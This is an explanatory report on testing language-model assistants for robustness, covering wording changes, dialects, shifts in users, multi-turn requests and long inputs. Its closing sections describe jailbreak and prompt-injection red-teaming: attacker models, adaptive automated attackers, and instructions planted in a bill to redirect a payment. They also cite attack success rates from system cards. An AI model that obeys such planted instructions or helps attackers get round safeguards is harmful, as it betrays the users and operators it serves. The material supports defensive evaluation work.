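Accuracy is 95% in both cases, so a model can have a high brittleness score without making many errors. Across the benchmarks, wording accounted for about half the variance for most of the open-weight models (those anyone can download) and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

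Romanou and colleagues also measured how far accuracy fell on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the fall, in percentage points, for the most damaging perturbation of each kind:

| Model | Word manipulation | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
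| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Putting quotation marks around the text caused the largest fall, about 21 points for Llama 3.1 8B. A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. These cases include any change of order, even between two models with almost equal scores.

The word-level tests damaged the text heavily. In the typing-error test, each word had a 50% chance of being altered. Claude Opus 4.5 lost the most points when the program inserted runs of up to ten spaces at random, often in the middle of words. Across all six kinds of word manipulation, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 3.2 points and GPT-5 lost 5.5. With only six benchmarks, the confidence intervals for the two models' worst losses overlap widely, so the results don't establish that GPT-5 is more fragile.

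GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and might do better with more. In a separate test on Claude Opus 4.5, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The researchers ran each condition once, so some of the variation they attribute to wording may be due to chance.

Both commercial models are more than a year old. The newest models may be steadier. GPT-6.2 Astra answered the near-identical questions of *Humanity's First Exam* very consistently, but that test did not include deliberate misspellings.

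### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

Two other groups of researchers think the field has exaggerated the problem. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) blame rigid grading, which can mark a correct answer wrong because it has an unexpected form. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the instructions around each question.

Under rigid scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on one science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an LLM judge instead compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points and the rankings of models became much more stable.

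This objection may apply to part of Brittlebench, which accepts a multiple-choice answer only inside a prescribed tag. With quotation marks around the text, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.9%, about what guessing would achieve. Some of its answers may have been correct but lacked the tag. A missing tag wouldn't bother a person reading the reply, but it is a real failure if the supplier's refund software needs the tag.

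Better grading didn't remove all the variation. When people graded a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions had the same result under all 12 sets of instructions. The other 27% got right answers under some sets and wrong answers under others, even though the average score barely changed.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that models become robust as they master a task. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, under 24 conditions that combined paraphrases, random characters, different numbers of examples and two temperatures. They counted a model as robust on a question only if its answer never changed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness, and the researchers conclude that very high accuracy on a task is a sign that a model is ready for use.

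That correlation comes largely from comparing easy tasks with hard ones, so it helps less in choosing between two models for the same task. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b both scored about 94%, but the larger model was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. Even models that do a task well can be somewhat inconsistent. On film reviews, where every model was 95% to 97% accurate, 6% to 19% of the reviews got a different verdict in at least one condition. Temperature, rather than wording, may have caused some of those changes.

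The three sets of results are mostly compatible because they measure different things. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions, which a company can write once and keep fixed, whereas customers word their questions in different ways. A model's average score can also stay stable while its individual answers change. Even Brittlebench found that paraphrases did little harm to most models' scores.

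Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would put less effort into measuring robustness separately, while Romanou and colleagues want it measured in every evaluation. For a company with a limit of one wrong refund promise in 1,000, measuring it every time is safer, because high average accuracy can't show whether the remaining errors fall on customers who write in a particular way.

### Tone and typing errors in patient messages

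In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant features of a patient's message change a model's medical advice. They altered each of about 200 cancer-related messages and Reddit posts in nine ways, such as adding typing errors, removing signs of gender, or making the writer sound uncertain or dramatic. Four models, including GPT-4, then advised whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinic, or receive a test or other resource.

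The researchers also reran the original messages to see how often the advice changed by chance. Advice about managing at home changed about seven percentage points more often after a perturbation than in these reruns. Dramatic language had the largest effect, at 13 points. Changes in this advice towards less care became about five points more common on average, but typing errors alone had no significant effect on them. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7% to 9% increase in suggestions to self-manage, but in the paper, that figure covers changes in either direction.

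Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Wrongly telling a patient to stay at home is usually more dangerous than recommending an unnecessary visit. The supplier should likewise count wrongly promised refunds separately from wrongly refused ones, for each kind of wording.

*Sense and Sensitivity* followed up this work by comparing five models with ten doctors. Measured against the doctors' majority advice, GPT-4o was 91.7% accurate on the original messages and the doctors were 90.5% accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by ten points on messages that it had itself rewritten to be more colourful. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and altering the messages often made this worse.

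The 2025 results seem to show the opposite problem, too little care. But the two measures behind that finding counted only changes towards less care, and changes towards more care could have offset them. The 2025 results also came from different models, so a team can't assume that its own model will err in either direction.

A dramatic rewrite can also add medical information. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) describes one set of such rewrites, made by asking for colourful language that makes the patient "sound more expressive". If "my chest hurts" becomes "my chest is killing me", the model may be correct to give more urgent advice.

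*Sense and Sensitivity* therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the doctors' majority advice had stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0, while the doctors' accuracy changed by only 0.8. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because it uses only cases on which the doctors were stable. The models' losses are still good evidence of a problem, although a dramatic message might change the urgency without changing a yes-or-no recommendation.

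### Dialects and second-language writers

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used grammar rules to convert multiple-choice questions into six varieties of English. For example, "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying" in African American English. They report accuracy losses of up to about 20%, counting only questions the model had answered correctly in standard American English.

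Counting only the questions a model first answered correctly exaggerates the loss, because a model that changes its answers at random can only get worse on those questions. On the exam questions in MMLU, the small model Gemma 2B scored 34.1% in both standard American and Singaporean English, but its accuracy fell by 21.6 points on the questions it had first answered correctly.

The unfiltered results are more useful to a company that wants to know how much worse its service will be. GPT-4o-mini lost 1.6 to 3.1 points on Singaporean English across the three benchmarks. The company would see 320 to 620 more failures in 20,000 conversations if every customer wrote in Singaporean English and the losses were the same in its service.

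A few grammatical features caused much of the drop in performance. Pan and colleagues examined three: using "y'all", leaving out "is" or "are", and using "it" where standard English has "there". Each accounted for at least 45% of the drop on the questions where it applied. Testers can therefore look for such features in real messages and test them one at a time.

Dialect text generated by rules may understate the problem, since Pan and colleagues cite work that found larger losses on African American English written by people. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) introduced a suitable test, with more than 1,200 reasoning questions that people rewrote in that dialect. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 struggled to identify and generate dialects. This is weaker evidence, since a model can understand a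 customer's question without identifying the dialect.

To simulate people writing in a second language, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency. They tested 34 open-weight models on 5,000 of these translations. They measured fluency on a four-point scale for each of content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. A one-point improvement in one of these was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale, compared with a gain of 0.21 points for a model ten times as large.

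The models rarely copied misspellings into their answers, but poorly organised requests tended to get poorly organised replies. Some of the loss may come from unclear requests rather than unusual English, because a low content score means the request itself is poorly developed. An LLM judge also graded the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.55).

Typing errors in a question do more harm when the task is to write code. In Brittlebench, models sometimes copied split words from the question into their programs, which then failed to run. Qwen3-32B's success rate on one programming test fell from 37.2% to 0.9%.

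### Machine-made paraphrases and translated tests

Machine-generated variants usually vary less than real messages. Romanou and colleagues suggest that an LLM's paraphrase may make a question easier by standardising the language. Llama 3.1 8B scored up to 3.2 points higher on paraphrased questions than on the originals. It can help to ask the LLM to write as a particular kind of user. The Princeton researchers asked for paraphrases in the style of hurried users, and some agents lost much more accuracy on those.

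Models can also imitate some second-language errors. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) gives the example "Translejt de following lajn" for a Polish speaker. For simplified phrasing, another kind of error, the researchers discarded implausible examples by hand and judged that the rest covered a reasonable range. But a list of plausible errors doesn't show how often customers make each one or which ones occur together, so the supplier still needs real messages to estimate a failure rate.

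Translated tests have similar weaknesses. If the supplier translates its English questions into German, a translator might turn "monthly payment" into "monatliche Zahlung", while a customer would probably write "Abschlag", the usual word on German electricity bills. "Abschlag" can also mean a discount, so the assistant could pass every translated test and still misunderstand real customers. Translation software also tends to correct spelling, and it won't reproduce the mixture of two languages that some customers use.

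Translation errors can also make the assistant look worse than it is. If 3% of the translations change the meaning of the question, a flawless assistant may score only 97%. Translated questions are still useful for comparing languages on identical content, once a fluent speaker has checked them. To decide whether the assistant is good enough for German-speaking customers, the supplier should use questions those customers wrote and have German speakers who know the refund policy grade the replies.

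## Testing new users, new subjects, later dates and longer conversations

Wording tests keep the question and vary how a customer puts it. After release, the customers and their questions change as well, and sometimes an old question gets a new answer. The supplier should test four kinds of shift:

- Different people ask. A marketing campaign brings in young tenants who have never had an electricity contract.
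- They ask about different subjects, such as a new tariff for heat pumps.
- Time passes, and people who have got used to chatbots write to them differently.
- The right answer changes. "What is my night rate?" stays the same word for word, but the price goes up on 1 April.

Researchers call a change in the inputs covariate shift, and a change in the right answer to the same input concept shift.

A change in the mix of customers can lower accuracy even if the system treats every kind of customer exactly as before. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time for established customers and 70% for newcomers:

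overall accuracy = share of established customers × 95% + share of newcomers × 70%

With 10% newcomers, overall accuracy is 92.5%. With 40%, it is 85%, and failures double from 1,500 to 3,000 a day. The supplier can use the same formula to predict that overall accuracy will drop below 90% once newcomers make up more than a fifth of the traffic.

This forecast needs a good estimate for newcomers, but a random sample may include too few of them. Only about 50 of 500 random conversations come from newcomers, so the 70% estimate for them has a margin of error of 13 points. If the supplier instead tests 250 conversations from each group, the margin for newcomers is under six points. It can then weight the two results by the share of conversations it expects from each group.

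### Holding out whole groups

If the supplier splits its logs at random, the same customers, subjects and weeks appear in both halves, and the test measures only how well the assistant handles conversations like those it was developed on. To test the assistant under shift, the supplier has to hold out a whole group of conversations. It could develop the assistant on conversations up to the end of September and test it on those from October to December. It could also hold out everything from one city, everything about solar panels, or everything written by customers in their first three months. As with any final test, the team must not use the held-out conversations during development.

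When the correct answers change, the supplier needs a different test. It loads next quarter's tariff sheet into a test copy of the assistant, asks the old questions again, and checks that the assistant gives the new price where it has changed and the old price everywhere else.

An assistant may score low on a held-out group of new users because their questions are harder, rather than because of shift. The supplier can check by building a second version using some of the newcomers' conversations as extra examples, then testing both versions on other newcomers' conversations. If the first version scores 70% and the second 72%, the questions are probably hard. If the second scores 90%, the first was missing something that the extra examples supplied.

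### LENS and its 73% loss

Seegmiller and Preum (2026) made this kind of comparison on a large scale in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between people and OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They used the English prompts to build 192 settings in which the training and test prompts came from different dates, user groups or regions. They grouped users by how early people had started using the service and how much they wrote.

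They then fine-tuned (trained further) three small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on the training prompts and the replies of OpenAI's models, producing 81 models. They compared each one with a model that had the same starting point but had learned from the target population. In each setting, both models answered 100 prompts from that population, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

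To measure how far apart two sets of prompts were, the researchers used MAUVE. This method turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorts the texts into clusters, and compares how the two sets are spread over the clusters. A score near 1 means that the sets are very similar, and a score near 0 that they hardly overlap. Random splits of WildChat scored 0.96. The shifted settings gave these averages:

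| Held out by | MAUVE | Lost (%) | Won (%) | Tied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44 | 37 | 16 |
| User group | 0.61 | 87 | 2 | 9 |
| Region | 0.05 | 88 | 1 | 9 |

The "73% average loss" in the paper's summary is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the model from the wrong population lost, not a fall in accuracy. An acceptable answer still counts as a loss if the judge slightly prefers the other one. The average also hides a large difference between the kinds of shift, because results were fairly close for dates but much more lopsided for the other two.

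MAUVE only partly predicted losses. As the gap between training and test dates grew, MAUVE fell and the models lost more often. But the models lost twice as often across user groups as across dates, even though prompts from different user groups were more alike. This may be because both competitors in the date settings learned from some of the same early months, while in the other settings their training prompts came from separate populations. The supplier can therefore use MAUVE to detect that its customers' messages have changed, but not to predict how many more failures to expect.

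It is also surprising that one model lost 88% of comparisons and won 1%, since both began as the same model and learned from the same kind of replies. The researchers measured MAUVE on random splits, but their head-to-head results cover only the shifted settings, so there is no baseline for how often a model loses without a shift. Language may explain part of the regional effect, because one of the sample prompts from Paris is in French even though the researchers had kept only conversations classified as English.

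The results are most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own logs. Each LENS model learned to follow instructions from at most 10,000 prompts written by a narrow population. A large commercial model has learned from a far wider range of people, so its performance should drop less when the users change, but LENS did not test one. If the supplier rents such a model, the parts it has fitted to its established customers are mainly the instructions, examples and documents, so those are most likely to fail new users.

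### Why older shift tests lost their value

Gupta and colleagues found that 14 published tests of distribution shift, from a collection of 101 pairs of training and test sets, no longer reveal a drop in performance. This seems to contradict LENS, but many of the other pairs still exposed failures, including almost all those for checking claims against evidence and for recognising paraphrases. On reading comprehension, no model both scored above 90 on familiar texts and kept a similar score on unfamiliar ones. The 14 tests show that some tasks have become easy, and a team that relies on them will learn little about a harder task.

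Seegmiller and Preum add that earlier studies usually assumed a shift between two collections without measuring it. Film reviews from two websites may be almost the same, so training a model on one site's reviews and testing it on the other's may involve little shift.

A more basic difficulty with modern models is that outsiders rarely know what a commercial model's training data contained, so they often cannot tell whether a test is "out of distribution", meaning unlike that data. A set of legal questions may resemble one model's training data but not another's. Gupta and colleagues reduced this problem by including Mistral-7B, whose release information suggested that its instruction training had left out the standard collections. Leaving them out of instruction training does not rule out similar material in the web pages the model was trained on earlier.

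The supplier can avoid the problem by defining shift relative to its own development cases, which it knows. Newcomers' conversations are new to the people who wrote the assistant's instructions, whatever the model's training data contained. To test knowledge of new facts, the supplier should use facts that appeared after the model's training ended, such as a billing rule introduced last month.

### The same task in 52 professions

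A model that does a task well in one field may do it badly in another. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on document editing in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The researchers paired every edit with its reverse. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merges the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so they needed no answer key. They chained ten pairs, or 20 edits, and compared the final document with the original.

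On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 80.9% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. The researchers called a model ready for a field if it scored at least 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was ready in only 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field where most models were ready, and they did worse on documents such as earnings statements. Each field has its own scoring rule, so small differences between fields mean little, and newer models may do better. But the gap between code and such documents is large enough that a company wanting help with its accounts should not rely on good results on code.

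Short tests also missed much of the damage. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but GPT-5 fell to 48% and Kimi K2.5 to 64% after 20 edits. A test should therefore have as many steps as the real job.

### Requests spread over several messages

Most test questions contain everything the model needs, but a customer may give the details over several messages. They might begin with "How much do you owe me?", then mention a move on 3 March, then a final bill that runs to 31 March, and finally a meter reading. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of giving details gradually, using 600 instructions for six tasks, such as writing programs, querying databases and solving school maths problems. The researchers split each instruction into pieces, and a language model playing the user revealed at most one piece per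 message.

The researchers also gave each model the original instruction and, separately, the pieces as a list, each in a single message. The list has the same rewording as the conversation but arrives all at once, so it separates the effect of rewording from that of spreading out the request. They ran each instruction ten times in each form on 15 models.

With the list, models kept 95% of their original score. In the spread-out conversations, scores fell by an average of 39% relative to the original. GPT-4.1, for instance, went from 91.7% to 70.7% on maths and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The score on a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details, and keep building on those guesses even after the user supplied the real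 details. Setting the temperature to zero did not solve the problem.

Researchers disagree about how realistic such simulated users are. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes part of the drop to simulated users who never corrected the model's wrong assumptions. A real customer would probably object to a refund calculated from the wrong moving date. But *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with about 1,000 real conversations and found that the simulated users cause too little friction, which could make test results too optimistic. The loss with real customers could therefore be smaller or larger than 39%.

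Results for newer models also conflict. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 solved 99% of 200 school maths problems when each was given in one message, and still solved 96% when the user added two details later. Its score fell to 80.5% only when the user also made two corrections and changed the task twice. Changing the task lowered the score the most, to 87.5% by itself.

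Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found a much larger drop from gradual disclosure alone. They took 414 tasks from the 2025 study and tested eight models, whose average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 55.4%. Two of the newer models scored as follows:

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several |
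|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 95 | 77 | 95 | 65 |
| Code | 96 | 93 | 97 | 88 |
| Database queries | 94 | 43 | 94 | 42 |
| Tool calls | 87 | 41 | 95 | 51 |

Both teams took their maths problems from the same collection, so the difference probably comes partly from how they tested the models. Tack and colleagues held back only two details and used mostly scripted messages, whereas Chen and colleagues split up the whole task and had a language model play a terse user. The older GPT-5.1 also lost only one point in the gentler test, so newer models can't fully explain the difference. The database scores look suspicious because five of the eight models, which vary widely in ability, got either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks right. This suggests that something in the test kept them from solving more. The results for code are more encouraging and suggest that models can learn to handle gradual requests.

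Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when a user suggests a change and then drops it. This lowered average accuracy by another eight points, to 47.4%. Even when the whole exchange was in one message, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.2%. In about 60% of the new errors in conversations, the final answer contained the rejected suggestion. A customer who writes "What if I paid monthly? No, leave it as it is" could therefore get the monthly price. The supplier should test such cases, because people comparing tariffs often change their minds.

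The closest test to the supplier's assistant is in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026), which studied systems that search documents before answering. It turned 750 questions into conversations and tested ten models with seven search methods. Answer quality fell by an average of 11.7% when the system searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest one. The search method with the best results on single questions lost the most points.

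Repeating the earlier details helps some systems more than others. In the 2025 study, repeating them in every message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59% to 65%, still far below its 93% for a single message. Handa and Azad found that repetition nearly closed the gap for some search methods. *Found in Conversation* (2026) instead trained several small models on their own single-message behaviour, which largely closed the gap. A supplier that rents its model can't train it this way, but the assistant could summarise the request and ask the customer to correct any wrong guesses before it calculates a refund.

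To measure the problem, the supplier can take 100 complete requests from its logs and split each into three or four parts. It can then run the original request, the parts listed in a single message, and the parts sent in separate messages, several times each. It should also replay the order in which real customers revealed their details, since an artificial split may be harder for the model than ordinary use.

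### Long documents

A long input can cause errors even when the request is complete. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reported that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells a database for finding relevant passages, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but later work by others supports it. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. As the input grew, the models got significantly worse at learning patterns and at tracking facts that change within the input. Some models that score similarly on simple recall tests differed on these tasks.

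The decline is clearer in some tests than in others. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over networks of facts, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% with 200,000 tokens and 60% with 922,000, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant. The comparison also starts at 200,000 tokens, so it can't show any decline at shorter lengths.

Problems can begin at much shorter lengths. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options. Jev scored 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% on inputs of about 20,000. The long and short inputs came from different test items, so the long ones may also have been harder. In another test, Jev and two general language models did worst when the sentence they needed was near the middle of the input.

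The supplier can measure the effect of length separately from question difficulty by asking the same questions at every length. For example, it can write 100 questions, each answerable from a single paragraph, and place that paragraph at the start, middle or end of 2,000, 20,000 and 100,000 tokens of other company documents. If accuracy is 96% at the shortest length and 85% at the longest, the assistant should receive a few relevant pages instead of the whole document store.

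## Testing against people who try to make it fail

Long documents and half-finished requests cause errors by accident, but some users will cause them on purpose. For example, a user might want a refund the supplier doesn't owe, or a screenshot of the assistant offering free electricity. The supplier can't tell from past messages how often such users will succeed, so it has to decide which attackers to plan for and then have someone play them.

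Most attacks take one of two forms. In a jailbreak, the user tries to persuade the model to do something it should refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the system reads, such as a web page or an uploaded letter, and the user may know nothing about them.

### Describing the attacker

A useful description covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, number of attempts and control over what the system reads. The supplier might plan for three people:

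| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Attempts | Text they control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | A €40 refund on an account that is owed nothing | The assistant's replies, and tips posted online | 20 a day | Their own messages |
| Fraudster with a forged landlord's letter | Another customer's address | The same | A handful, because staff may see the uploads | A document |
| Someone who has broken into an outside firm's outage feed | A false safety message to every customer | The format of the feed | One or two before somebody notices | A tool's output |

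The attacker's goal should be something a program can check, such as a refund proposed on the wrong account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes one such test. A language model without the usual safety training acts as the attacker. It can make up to 400 calls to the target and learns when a safeguard has blocked it. A program then checks whether the attacker reached its goal.

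When a test's goal is vague, people argue afterwards about whether an attack succeeded. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours attacking the same model's cybersecurity safeguards and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that the model had supplied only material the company's policy allows. Four of the 11 produced a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw), but a second, weaker model had supplied the critical parts. The number of successful attacks is zero, four or 11, depending on how success is defined.

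### Success rates and the worst case

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their stated goal. Testers calculate it per attempt or per scenario, counting a scenario as breached if at least one attempt succeeds. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose the supplier tries 50 attacks in each of 100 refund scenarios, and 100 of the 5,000 attempts succeed, a per-attempt rate of 2%. The per-scenario rate is also 2% if all the successes fall in two scenarios, but it is 60% if they are spread over 60, and an attacker who knows which attack to use can breach all 60.

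The second figure is the worst-case risk over a set of allowed attacks:

worst-case risk = (1/n) Σᵢ max L(xᵢ, a), with the maximum over all attacks a in the set A

Here xᵢ is one of n situations, and L is 1 if attack a succeeds in it and 0 if it fails. HELM's robustness score uses the same idea with a short list of misspellings. The list of possible attacks is practically endless, so the worst case a tester measures is only a lower bound on the true one. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) therefore defines vulnerability relative to a fixed family of attacks. The attack success rate estimates vulnerability only to that family.

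### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that its product "blocks 99% of attacks" even though a patient attacker would usually get through in an afternoon. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is pass@k, with a successful attack counted as a pass.

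Some attackers can succeed just by repeating a request. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts. At that rate, a customer who asks three times has a 94% chance of getting the refund.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Some situations are much easier to breach than others, and an attack that has failed once will probably fail again. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers breached Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. Successes can also cluster. In a later test,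 in which Claude Opus 5 controlled a computer through its screen, five of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Learning can raise the success rate of repeated attempts, because an attacker who studies each refusal may do better on the next one.

Testers can't calculate the attack success rate over 100 attempts from the rate on one, so they should report the rate for several numbers of attempts. Suppose attacks on two versions of the assistant both succeed 2% of the time on one attempt. In version A, one refund situation in 50 fails under any attack and the others never fail, so the rate is still 2% after 100 attempts. In version B, every situation has an independent 2% chance of failing on each attempt, so the rate after 100 attempts is 87%. The supplier could limit attempts, for example by locking the refund tool after three rejected requests on an account, but this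 would help only with version B.

### Four ways to find attacks

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | Low | Attacks that somebody has already found | Fast, once developers have seen the set |
| Automated search | Thousands of model calls per target | Mostly variations on strategies the program has learned | Slower, because testers can rerun the search on each new version |
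| Expert red team | Days or weeks of skilled work | New kinds of failure, in the few places the experts look | Findings may lapse with the next release |
| Public competition | Prizes and organisation | A wide range of ideas, on the targets offered | The winning attacks become a fixed set |

A fixed set of attacks is still useful because it gives every version the same test, which quickly shows whether an update has reopened an old vulnerability. But it is a poor estimate of what attackers can do. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) tried roughly 50,000 fixed, template-based attacks on each of several leading models, and at most 0.2% succeeded. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from an attacking model that rewrote its messages after each refusal, and these usually took one or two rewrites.

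Automated search needs a reliable way to check whether an attack succeeded, because an LLM judge's false positives accumulate over thousands of attempts. Expert teams can notice harms that no program was designed to detect, but their results depend heavily on who is on the team and how long they work. If a good team finds nothing in 74 hours, breaking the model would probably take that team more than a few days.

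Some of the best fixed sets of attacks come from competitions. Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection (injection through material the system reads) has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which the firm chose from public contests because they worked on several models. Anthropic notes that models targeted in those contests typically do worse on the benchmark, because people tailored attacks to them, and it leaves those models out of its comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but the published rates are therefore for attacks written against other models.

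These sets become outdated within months. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that when Opus 5 came out, attacks on the benchmark had a 2.0% success rate against it after 15 attempts. By September 2026 the rate was 4.8%, after an update added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to the reported results. Anthropic had also changed the test to have an older model answer some requests, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

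### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers tune a defence until it stops the attacks they know about. The defence may have learned to recognise superficial features of those attacks, and an attacker who can see which messages get through will change those features. The attacker also has the advantage of acting after the defence is in place. A realistic test therefore lets the attacker practise against the finished system with its filters switched on.

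Two tests in Anthropic's system card show how much the attacker's skill matters. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each one. It succeeded in 2.7% of attempts on Opus 5 and 9.3% on Fable 5.1. A second attacker, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.9% of attempts on Opus 5 and 56.9% on Fable 5.1. The ranking reversed, so a buyer who saw only the first test would have picked the model that was worse at resisting the second attacker.

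Anthropic calls the second test highly permissive, which is partly fair. The attacker practised on the same scenarios it was tested on, while real attackers seldom know the target so well and risk detection with each attempt. But the first attacker had trained only against earlier Claude models and was used unchanged on the new ones, so its low success rates may make the new models look more robust than they are.

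The tests also showed that a safeguard against one kind of misuse had left the system more open to another, a fault that no test of the model alone could have found. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter triggers, the system passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack went through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. Because the filter decides which requests each model answers, these results are not a clean comparison of the two models.

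### Scoring usefulness and safety together

An assistant that refuses to open documents is immune to instructions hidden in them, and useless for much of its work. AgentDojo, a benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs introduced in 2024, therefore measures both. It has 97 user tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking settings. Pairing these with attackers' goals gives 629 test cases. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and text planted in the bill tells it to send money elsewhere. A program inspects the accounts afterwards and calculates three scores:

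- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

The last two need not add up to 100%, because an agent can stop halfway and satisfy nobody. Suppose the supplier compares three versions of its assistant on uploaded letters:

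| Version | Benign utility (%) | Utility under attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 90 | 62 | 25 |
| Filter that ends the conversation | 84 | 10 | 2 |
| Filter that removes the suspicious text and continues | 88 | 80 | 4 |

The second version has the lowest attack success rate, but anyone who can slip a suspicious sentence into a customer's letter can stop that customer from getting help, and the filter also ends some conversations when there is no attack. The third version is probably the better product if a second check protects the refunds. AgentDojo is meant to be extended with new attacks and defences, and a team that runs only the attacks supplied with it is again testing against a fixed set.

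### Figures from the 2026 system cards

A system card is the document in which a laboratory publishes its tests of a new model. Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 gives these prompt-injection results for Fable 5.1, including requests that the older models answered. The percentages are shares of attempts, except in the first row, where they are the chance of at least one success within the budget:

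| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1, 10, 15 | 0.1%, 0.7%, 1.0% | – |
| Coding, first attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 | 9.3%; 31 scenarios breached | 2.1%; 18 breached |
| Coding, stronger attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 | 56.9%; 38 breached | 12.8%; 36 breached |
| Controlling a computer, 14 scenarios | 200 | 0.07%; 2 breached | 0.07%; 2 breached |
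| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | 10 | 2.6%; 10 breached | 0%; 0 breached |

The safeguards inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browsing test, a second safeguard also blocks dangerous actions. Together they stopped every attack, but the attacks had first worked on Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to the safeguards. By the 3/n rule, even attacks of this kind could still succeed in up to 2.7% of scenarios.

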